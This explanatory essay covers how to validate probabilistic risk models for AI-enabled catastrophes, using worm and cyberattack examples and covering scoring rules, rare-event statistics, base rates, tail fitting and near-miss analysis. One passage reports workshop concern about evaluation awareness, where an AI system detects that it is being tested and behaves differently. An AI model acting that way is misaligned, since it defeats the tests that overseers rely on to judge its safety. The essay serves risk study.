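# Validating probabilistic risk models for advanced AI

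## Risk models, probabilities and what it means to validate them

A probabilistic risk model for advanced AI sets out the paths by which an AI system, or a person using one, could cause harm, and gives a probability and a size of harm for each path. Developers and regulators want such models because tests of an AI system's capabilities don't estimate how much harm to expect from it. Validating a risk model means testing whether its estimates are accurate enough for their intended use. Insurers can compare a flood model's estimates with flood records, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes because they have not happened, and the AI systems themselves change within months.

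*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical output of a risk model as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. A hypothetical output would be a 5% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause more than $10 billion of damage in 2027. For scale, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack at about $10 billion. NotPetya was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, and it did severe damage far beyond its Ukrainian targets.

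The outcome in 2027 would not settle whether the 5% estimate is right. If the year passes without such losses, that favours 5% over 20% by a factor of less than 1.2, because the probability of a year without them is 0.95 if the true figure is 5% and 0.80 if it is 20%. If the losses do occur, they favour 20% by a factor of four, but the modeller can fairly reply that events with a 5% probability happen one time in twenty.

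People may not agree whether the event took place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's part in an attack, and that damage figures vary widely from source to source. A fair test therefore needs a rule, fixed before the year begins, for what counts as AI-assisted and whose damage figure to use.

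Some numerical claims are easier to refute than this one. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If yearly losses show no increase, the modellers know they have something to review. This check works because total losses include thousands of ordinary attacks. In most years, the data cannot test a claim about the single worst attack.

Conditional claims are even harder to validate. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for their accurate short-range forecasts), with 17 to 21 people in each wave. The respondents estimated the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write "elite exploits", attack code that takes over widely used software without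 any action by the user. Halstead and Righetti think AI systems have not met that condition. If they are right, the damage in 2026 cannot be used to test the tripled estimate.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that a Society for Risk Analysis committee spent four years trying to define "risk", then advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. Much of the work on AI risk has adopted an older definition, which Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They described a risk analysis as answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

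This differs from the common formula "probability times consequence". A 4% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.04% chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected loss of $40 million, but a government would prepare for them quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick keep probability and consequence separate. They sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst, to get a curve showing the chance of losing at least any given amount. If the two scenarios above are the only ones and cannot both happen, the chance of losing at least $1 billion is 4.04% and the chance of losing at least $100 billion is 0.04%. "An X% chance of more than $Y" is one point on such a curve, and a risk model can be roughly right at one point and badly wrong at another.

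Kaplan and Garrick answer the obvious objection that no list of scenarios is complete by adding a category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. They treat the absence of such scenarios from the record so far as evidence about how frequent they are. That evidence has some value for a type of reactor with a long operating history, but very little for an AI system released last month, where the estimate for this category is close to a guess.

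### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts put a probability on a scenario by breaking it into steps. This is the core of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the probabilities of an accident's component events and combine them. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which examined accidents in American nuclear power plants.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each point where there are two possible outcomes. As a made-up example, suppose that criminal groups try to release an AI-written worm twice a year, and that the attack code works against widely used software with probability 0.2. If it works, the worm escapes containment with probability 0.25. If it escapes, the damage exceeds $10 billion with probability 0.1.

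| End of the branch | Probability per attempt | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code fails | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Code works, defenders contain the worm | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Worm escapes, damage up to $10 billion | 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Worm escapes, damage above $10 billion | 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.01 |

The last row gives a chance of about 1% a year.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it, joined by AND and OR gates. Suppose the unwanted event is the worm escaping containment, which requires network filters to miss the worm AND software patches to arrive too late. If each failure has a probability of 0.5 and the two are independent, the probability of escape is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as in the event tree. But the same understaffed security team may manage both the filters and the patches.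 When one shared cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If the filters and the patches always fail together, the probability of escape is 0.5, and the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm doubles to about 2%, even though the probability of each failure is unchanged.

### What a probability means for a single event

That 1% involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, so even someone who knew every number in the tree exactly could not say whether next year's attempts would succeed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here about whether 0.2 and 0.25 are close to the right numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, since historical data are scarce and developers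 cannot infer an AI system's behaviour from its design.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. The year 2027 will occur only once, so a frequentist has to place it in a class of similar years or imagine running it many times. On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how confident someone is, so it can apply to an event that never recurs. Kaplan and Garrick define the scale with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as that they would draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

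Kaplan and Garrick combine the readings by stating a probability distribution over an unknown frequency, which shows uncertainty about the frequency that a single percentage hides. For example, one modeller might be certain that $10 billion worms strike at a rate of 10 per 1,000 years, while her colleague thinks rates of 1 and 19 per 1,000 years are equally likely. Both would forecast a 1% chance of an attack next year, so they would score the same on any test of that one forecast. If the attack happened, she would stay at 1%, but he would put 95% on the higher rate and raise his forecast for the following year to 1.8%.

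Kaplan and Garrick thought there was a correct probability in the limited sense that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same one. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that even familiar probabilities depend on the forecaster's choices. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably placed her in the category of women with a particular gene mutation and looked up how many of them developed the disease. Other doctors, using other categories, could have given her another number. The worm survey fits Höltgen's view better. The respondents had all read an interim version of the same report, yet they disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-tier attackers are. They brought different background knowledge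 to it, so Kaplan and Garrick's principle could still hold for ideal reasoners. If Höltgen is right, validating a method means checking how well its forecasts do over a set of events, because there is no true probability in the world to compare them with.

### Four checks that go by the name of validation

People who call a risk model validated may have any of four checks in mind, and confusion between them does real harm.

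The least demanding check is of the arithmetic, to confirm that the branches of the tree add up to 1 and that the code performs the multiplication the modeller intended. A check of the structure examines whether the tree has the right branches and connections. A reviewer who noticed the understaffed security team would have found a structural error that changed the estimate by a factor of two. A check of the inputs compares single numbers, such as the 0.2 for working attack code, with experiments or incident data. The last check compares outputs with outcomes, and it is the only one that tests the final estimate directly. Running a risk model on a past period and comparing the results with the record is called backtesting.

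Passing the earlier checks does not guarantee passing the last. Suppose a reviewer confirms the worm tree's arithmetic and structure and finds each of its four inputs (the number of attempts and the three probabilities) accurate to within a factor of two. If all four are half their true values, the expected number of $10 billion worms is 0.16 a year, not the tree's 0.01, and the yearly chance of at least one is about 15%. The estimate can be this far off even with inputs that most people would consider good for this field.

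Inputs also become outdated. The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey, which closed in January 2026, expected AI to bring elite exploits within reach of moderately skilled hackers in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Later in 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude Mythos proved dramatically better at writing exploits than earlier systems, and Halstead and Righetti now say both forecasts appear conservative.

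Researchers do not always distinguish between these checks. In their abstract, Murray and colleagues describe their methodology as "validated through extensive application" to cyber offence. Extensive application shows that a team can carry out the method and produce numbers, but not that the numbers are accurate. In the same paper, they concede that risk models are hard to validate empirically because data on harm traceable to AI is scarce.

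### Calibration and scoring rules

The most familiar measure of agreement between forecasts and outcomes is calibration. For example, about one in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 10% probability should occur. Höltgen uses a broader definition, under which a set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen, so forecasts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are calibrated if exactly one of the three events occurs. On this definition, a single forecast is calibrated only if it is 0 or 1 and correct, which means a 5% estimate for a single catastrophe cannot be calibrated by itself. Höltgen also shows that calibration helps a decision-maker foresee total gains and losses when it holds separately within groups of events that matter equally. A risk model with an excellent record on ordinary phishing losses may therefore still give misleading estimates for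 worms that cause $10 billion in damage.

Calibration also doesn't measure how well a forecaster can tell one case from another. A forecaster who gives every firm the average chance of a break-in is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which firm to protect. Scoring rules address both problems by giving each forecast a penalty that depends on the probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a final probability of 4% to a disruptive, AI-enabled attack by a state on critical infrastructure in a G20 country. No such attack happened, so p = 0.04 and x = 0.

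The Brier score is (p − x)², and lower is better:

- No attack, as happened: (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016
- Had there been an attack: (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Again lower is better:

- No attack, as happened: −ln 0.96 = 0.04
- Had there been an attack: −ln 0.04 = 3.22

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q but announces p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is lowest at p = q.

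The choice between the Brier and logarithmic rules matters a good deal for catastrophes. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% probability, another gives it 0.01%, and the disaster happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998. These are almost equal, although the second forecaster thought the disaster a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who had said 0% would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule and a penalty of exactly 1 under Brier's. We can learn little from one outcome under either rule, and for rare events we need a very large number of outcomes.

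### Outcomes that the models exist to prevent

In 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. The participants judged validation and updating to be among the most technically underdeveloped parts of the field. A workshop is not a representative survey, but this judgment carries some weight as an admission, since Murray and others who build such models co-wrote the paper.

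According to the paper, nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the outcomes needed for the comparison are the ones the model is supposed to help people avoid. The participants proposed partial tests but did not resolve this dilemma.

Data on smaller incidents may not be enough to validate a model of catastrophic ones. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack causing $100 billion of damage, which would require a blackout of roughly a week for around 100 million people. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused. A risk model that fits the recorded attacks perfectly could still be wrong about an attack that large.

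Acting on an estimate makes it even harder to check. If a risk model gives a high figure and the developer responds by adding safeguards, a year without incidents is equally consistent with an accurate warning and a false alarm. Telling them apart would require an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguards, and that estimate comes from another risk model.

The dilemma is less strict for harms below the scale of a civilisational disaster. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, which did not involve AI, caused ten times that much damage. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100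 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Those forecasts can be scored once such an event occurs, or in 2051 if none does.

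## How much evidence a very small probability needs

A run of years without a catastrophe is evidence that catastrophes are rare, but weaker evidence than most people expect. By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the probability per trial is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

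- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If the true probability were above the 95% upper bound, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The chance that the true probability is below the bound also depends on what one believed before seeing the data, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

To show in this way that an annual risk is below 1%, we would need about 300 years without the event. Four such years rule out only annual probabilities above 53%. We calculated this figure exactly because the approximation is poor for so few trials.

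The standard for civil transport aircraft is much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They don't consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this failure rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running continuously would need about 340 years, and the design would have to stay the same throughout.

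Disputes about AI risk are often between two particular estimates, in which case comparing likelihoods is more useful. Suppose one modeller puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. A quiet year has a probability of 0.99 on the first estimate and 0.999 on the second, so it favours the second by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take 331 quiet years (ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99)), with no other evidence, to favour 0.1% by a factor of 20, which most statisticians would call strong evidence. Even if 0.1% is correct, there is a 28% chance of a catastrophe within 331 years, and a single catastrophe favours the 1% estimate by a factor of ten.

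### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, as computers took over more of the controls of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. They calculated that the expected time to see a single failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. One failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

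One of the two possible shortcuts they examined is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the way failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Programmers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

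The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each answer, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs and the errors are independent, at least two versions will be wrong on the same input about three times in a trillion. Engineers can measure each version's error rate, but they can't verify that the errors are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would think the system over 300 times safer than it was.

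Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The experiment could detect this because the programs were fairly unreliable. Butler and Finelli argue that such experiments can disprove a model of joint failure but can never validate it for ultra-reliable software.

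Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument about an observer who has no prior view of the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to the system surviving another s hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. The developer's past successes don't help much either. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer who began with no view of the method should give the next product an 11/12 chance of success, and the remaining 1/12 chance of failure is enormous by aviation standards.

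Ultra-reliable software may still be possible. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence for that reliability came from long use of many copies. Littlewood and Strigini's claim is about what engineers can know before such use. They therefore recommended designing the surrounding system to rely less heavily on the software. British nuclear guidelines already did this by never allowing analysts to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

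Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of this sort. Looking back twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having done so and said the limits depend on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had by then made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts about such testing are whether the test set-up is sound and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

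Similarly, an AI developer can run three million test prompts and, if none produces dangerous output, claim a bound of one in a million. But the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and attackers search for prompts that work. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also raised the problem of evaluation awareness, where an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

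### Combining tests with prior knowledge

If testing alone can't supply enough evidence, engineers can add what they knew before the tests began. Bayesian inference can combine the two, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. When the tests produce few failures or none, the result depends heavily on details of this distribution that nobody can justify.

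With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor has to state only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this belief for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

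Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. This figure follows from the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million miles if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the safety target, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident.

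These figures follow from the odds in the least favourable case, where the car either just meets the target or is just worse than a human driver. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%, so the road test only has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171.

So most of the support for the claim comes from the prior belief. Even so, the prior belief reduces the RAND figure only by a factor of four, while the shortfalls that Butler and Finelli described are factors of thousands or more. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify. They also show that, with this prior belief, no number of clean miles can support a claim that the car is safer than the original target.

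The main question is whether anyone can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest counting how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. They mean this for simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can't yet prove that machine-learning software is correct. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that careful design and proof are best treated as evidence that a program has no faults at all. If an engineer is rightly 99% confident of this, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. That argument can work for a reactor shutdown system with a few lines of code. But there is no comparable set of past cases to count for a large AI system, or for the criminals who might misuse it.

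Poor records can also make the method's results less conservative than intended. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the log conservatively. Databases of cyberattacks that omit AI's part in each attack have a similar gap.

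These methods have made statistical claims about safety better reflect the evidence, but they still need data. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, still treats demonstrating safety through miles driven as impractical for rare catastrophic events.

### Old trials stop counting

The calculations so far assume that the probability stays the same from one trial to the next. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car needs if its manufacturer updates it after 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and no further testing is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million new miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, well over twice what the first version needed, because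 the old miles are not evidence about whether the update made the car worse.

Whether an AI catastrophe happens depends on much more than one product. Developers release new AI systems, the number and skill of the users change, and defenders adapt. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models represent one likely line of attack against one assumed set of defences, although attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month.

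Suppose each year's record loses half its value as evidence with every year that passes. Then even an endless run of years without an event counts for no more than two years of fresh evidence (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the 95% upper bound on the annual risk never falls below about 78%. If the record loses a tenth of its value each year, the limit is ten years of evidence and a bound of about 26%. The bound can reach 1% only if the record loses no more than about 1/300 of its value each year. Nobody knows the right rate of decay for AI, but a rate that low would be hard to defend for a technology that changes within months.

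To measure uplift, the increase in risk due to AI, analysts have to know how attackers perform without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarcer as attackers build AI into their operations in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Analysts may then have to recruit participants and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

### What survivors can observe

Clean records pose a further problem when the event is human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it. Every historian therefore finds a record without extinctions, whether the annual risk was 1% or 0.1%. If this reasoning is right, the 331 event-free years don't favour the lower figure at all, let alone by a factor of 20. Researchers on existential risk call this bias an anthropic shadow.

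Critics reply that survival is still evidence, even for people who could not have observed the alternative. Suppose a woman thinks the annual risk of human extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. She goes into a sleep of 331 years, from which she will wake only if humanity survives. Her chance of waking is 72% if the lower figure is right and 3.6% if the higher one is, so when she wakes she should favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie gives a similar example, in which every marksman in a firing squad misses the prisoner. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him.

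Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that the sleeper and the prisoner both existed before the danger. Someone born in the last of the 331 years was not alive to face the earlier danger, so she takes her existence as given. The critic can reply that she was more likely to exist if the risk was low, and that she should count her existence as evidence of low risk. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence about the world, which philosophers have not settled.

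Whether humanity's survival counts as evidence of low risk matters less for advanced AI than for hazards such as asteroid impacts, where the record is long enough to seem reassuring. The record for extinction by advanced AI is very short. Four years without extinction favour an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 1.04 if survival counts as evidence, and favour neither if it doesn't. This problem doesn't arise for a computer worm that causes $10 billion in damage, because plenty of people would be left to record it. The absence of such worms is therefore ordinary evidence that they are rare.

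### Scoring forecasters on small probabilities

A forecasting tournament seems to avoid the need to watch for one event for 331 years. Organisers can ask hundreds of questions about different unlikely events in a single year and see whose probabilities score best.

Suppose that every event has a true probability of 1%. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the expected advantage of the better forecaster is the square of the other's error:

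(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question

Chance easily hides an advantage this small. The forecaster who says 0.1% scores better by 0.000099 in the 99% of cases where the event does not happen, and worse by 0.0179 in the other 1%. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.00179 per question, or 22 times the average advantage. The standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the advantage equals two standard errors after about 2,000 questions ((2 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)²).

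Under the logarithmic score, the average advantage rises to 0.014, but the standard deviation rises to 0.23, and the comparison still takes about 1,100 questions. The requirement grows in proportion as the probabilities fall:

| True probability, which one forecaster states | Other forecast | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 180 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,100 |
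| 0.1% | 0.01% | 20,000 | 11,000 |

Even these numbers understate how many questions are needed. With 2,000 questions, the expected gap is two standard errors, so the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. The questions must also be independent. A hundred questions about cyberattacks in the same year are not independent, because one new AI system could change the answers to all of them.

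For *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected all 6,707 questions available from three public forecasting tournaments (Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell). Half of the questions had not yet resolved. Telling 1% from 0.1% in a tournament would therefore take well over half as many questions as all three had resolved by then, and every question would have to be about an event with a probability near 1%.

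These figures mean that no tournament of a realistic size can test probabilities far below 1%. In 2013 Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, warned that yes-or-no forecasts also don't measure exposure, the amount that people stand to lose. Someone may forecast accurately whether an attack will cost more than $10 billion and still have no idea whether it will cost $11 billion or $500 billion.

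Tournaments can test forecasts of smaller events that happen often. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% annual chance of a serious ransomware attack, two years provide 2,000 outcomes. These can test a forecast for the average hospital if the attacks are largely independent. If one worm hits 300 hospitals in a week, those attacks are closer to a single outcome, and catastrophe models are meant to estimate the risk of such widespread attacks.

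Intermediate quantities are also easier to test, because their probabilities are larger. In the earlier worm example, the attack code works with probability 0.2. Telling 20% from 2% under the Brier score takes only about 80 outcomes, which engineers can get by trying attack code on isolated computers. The last step of the tree is much harder to test. It gives a 10% chance that an escaped worm causes more than $10 billion of damage, and telling 10% from 1% takes about 180 escaped worms. At the tree's rate of one escaped worm every ten years, collecting that many would take about 1,800 years.

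## Estimating the probability of events with few or no precedents

Observing how often a rare catastrophe occurs could take centuries, so analysts have to estimate its probability from other evidence. They can use the length of time without a catastrophe, the sizes of smaller losses, near misses, tests of AI systems, or written scenarios. Each method needs an assumption that links this evidence to the catastrophe, and for AI that assumption is usually the weakest part of the estimate.

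### Base rates when nothing has happened

A base rate is normally the number of events divided by the number of years. If there have been none, this gives a probability of zero, which is absurd for something that could plainly happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids the problem. If an event happened in s of n trials, the rule gives it this probability in the next trial:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

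Laplace initially treated every value of the unknown probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, updated on the observed trials, and took the average of the resulting distribution. This estimate equals the frequency of the event after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

Statisticians often prefer Harold Jeffreys's prior, which puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 and 1. Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with probabilities or odds. His prior gives an estimate of (s + ½)/(n + 1), which is roughly half of Laplace's when no events have been recorded.

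| Record with no events | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1/12 = 8.3% a year | 0.5/11 = 4.5% a year |
| 70 years | 1/72 = 1.4% a year | 0.5/71 = 0.7% a year |

Both record lengths are defensible for AI. Researchers usually date the field from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, 70 years ago. Someone who thinks only modern machine learning is relevant might count from 2016. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 leaves a record of about four years, for which Laplace's rule gives 17%. The choice of reference class (the set of past cases treated as comparable) therefore changes the answer by a factor of 12, while the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys changes it by a factor of about two.

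The analyst also has to choose which events to count. No AI-written worm has caused $10 billion in damage, but one other worm, NotPetya, has. If we count all worms since the Morris worm of 1988, we have one event of that size in 38 years, and Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 2/40, or 5%.

Neither formula uses information about how the harm would come about. After ten years without the event, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 8.3% for the next year, whether the event is a $10 billion worm or human extinction. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI catastrophe, at most one of which can happen in a year, and none has happened in ten years. Applying the rule to each kind separately gives a total of 83%, compared with 8.3% if the analyst treats all ten as one category.

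Like the rule of three, both formulas assume a constant probability. This is clearly wrong for the 70-year record, since no AI system in 1960 could have attacked a computer network. The shorter records are more relevant, but they contain so little evidence that the starting distribution largely determines the answer. These base rates are most useful as a check on other methods. A modeller who estimates a probability of one in a million for a harm with a four-year record should be able to say what other evidence justifies that figure.

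### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value theory uses the sizes of recorded events to estimate the probability of larger ones. Hydrologists, for example, use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x, given loss > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

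The analyst fits two numbers to the recorded losses. The scale σ reflects how far losses typically exceed the threshold, and the tail parameter ξ determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. A higher ξ means a heavier tail. When ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses is a poor predictor of future losses.

As a made-up example, suppose that a database records five cyberattacks a year that cost more than $100 million, and that σ is also $100 million. The frequency of much larger attacks depends overwhelmingly on ξ:

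| ξ | Attacks above $10 billion | Attacks above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Once in 18,000 years | Once in 36 million years |
| 0.8 | Once in 48 years | Once in 850 years |
| 1.3 | Once in 8 years | Once in 50 years |

Ten years of such data can't distinguish between these rows. With 50 recorded losses and a best estimate of 0.8 for ξ, the standard error is about (1 + 0.8)/√50, or 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3. A full analysis would adjust σ together with ξ, but this narrows the range only a little.

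The method also assumes that future losses will come from the same process as the recorded ones. This is reasonable for a river whose course and climate are stable. AI could change the number of attacks above the threshold and the shape of the tail, for example by letting one group attack thousands of firms at once. A tail fitted to attacks by humans would then describe the wrong process, however many losses the database contained. Even without such a change, the method may have to extrapolate far beyond the recorded losses, as it would for the grid attack that GovAI examined.

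### Scoring near misses

Precursor analysis estimates the probability of a catastrophe from events that went part of the way towards one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an accident precursor programme since 1979. Its analysts enter an equipment failure or other event at a real power plant into a probabilistic risk assessment of that plant. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure probability, and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The analysts put the conditional chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

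Adding up these conditional probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate, even if no accident has occurred. The worm tree from earlier shows how this works, with its 0.25 chance that a working worm escapes and its 0.1 chance that an escaped worm causes more than $10 billion of damage. Suppose that four worms with working code appear in ten years and one of them escapes:

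- Counting worms with working code: 4 × 0.25 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 a year
- Counting escaped worms: 1 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 a year

Each calculation covers the whole risk, so an analyst who added them would count that risk twice. Counting worms with working code gives more events but relies on two assumed probabilities. Counting escapes relies on only one assumed probability, but it gives a count of one, which could easily have been zero or two by chance.

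Both calculations still rely on the risk model for the probability that an escaped worm causes $10 billion of damage. If the correct value is 0.5 rather than 0.1, we could not learn this from worms that were contained, however many there were. Near misses are therefore good evidence about the early steps of an accident but weak evidence about the final one.

Nuclear analysts have advantages that AI analysts mostly lack. Plant operators must report significant failures, the number of operating years is known, and engineers have a detailed model of how each plant can fail. AI incidents short of a catastrophe can also serve as precursors, but without a common duty to report them, a rise in reported incidents may only mean that more companies are disclosing them. Analysts also need a defensible estimate of how likely each incident was to become worse, but they have no established model of an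 AI catastrophe to calculate it from.

### Measuring how often an AI system gives a rare output

AI systems have an advantage over reactors because engineers can run them millions of times. Much of the research on rare AI failures is about estimating the probability that a language model will produce an output too rare to turn up in ordinary testing.

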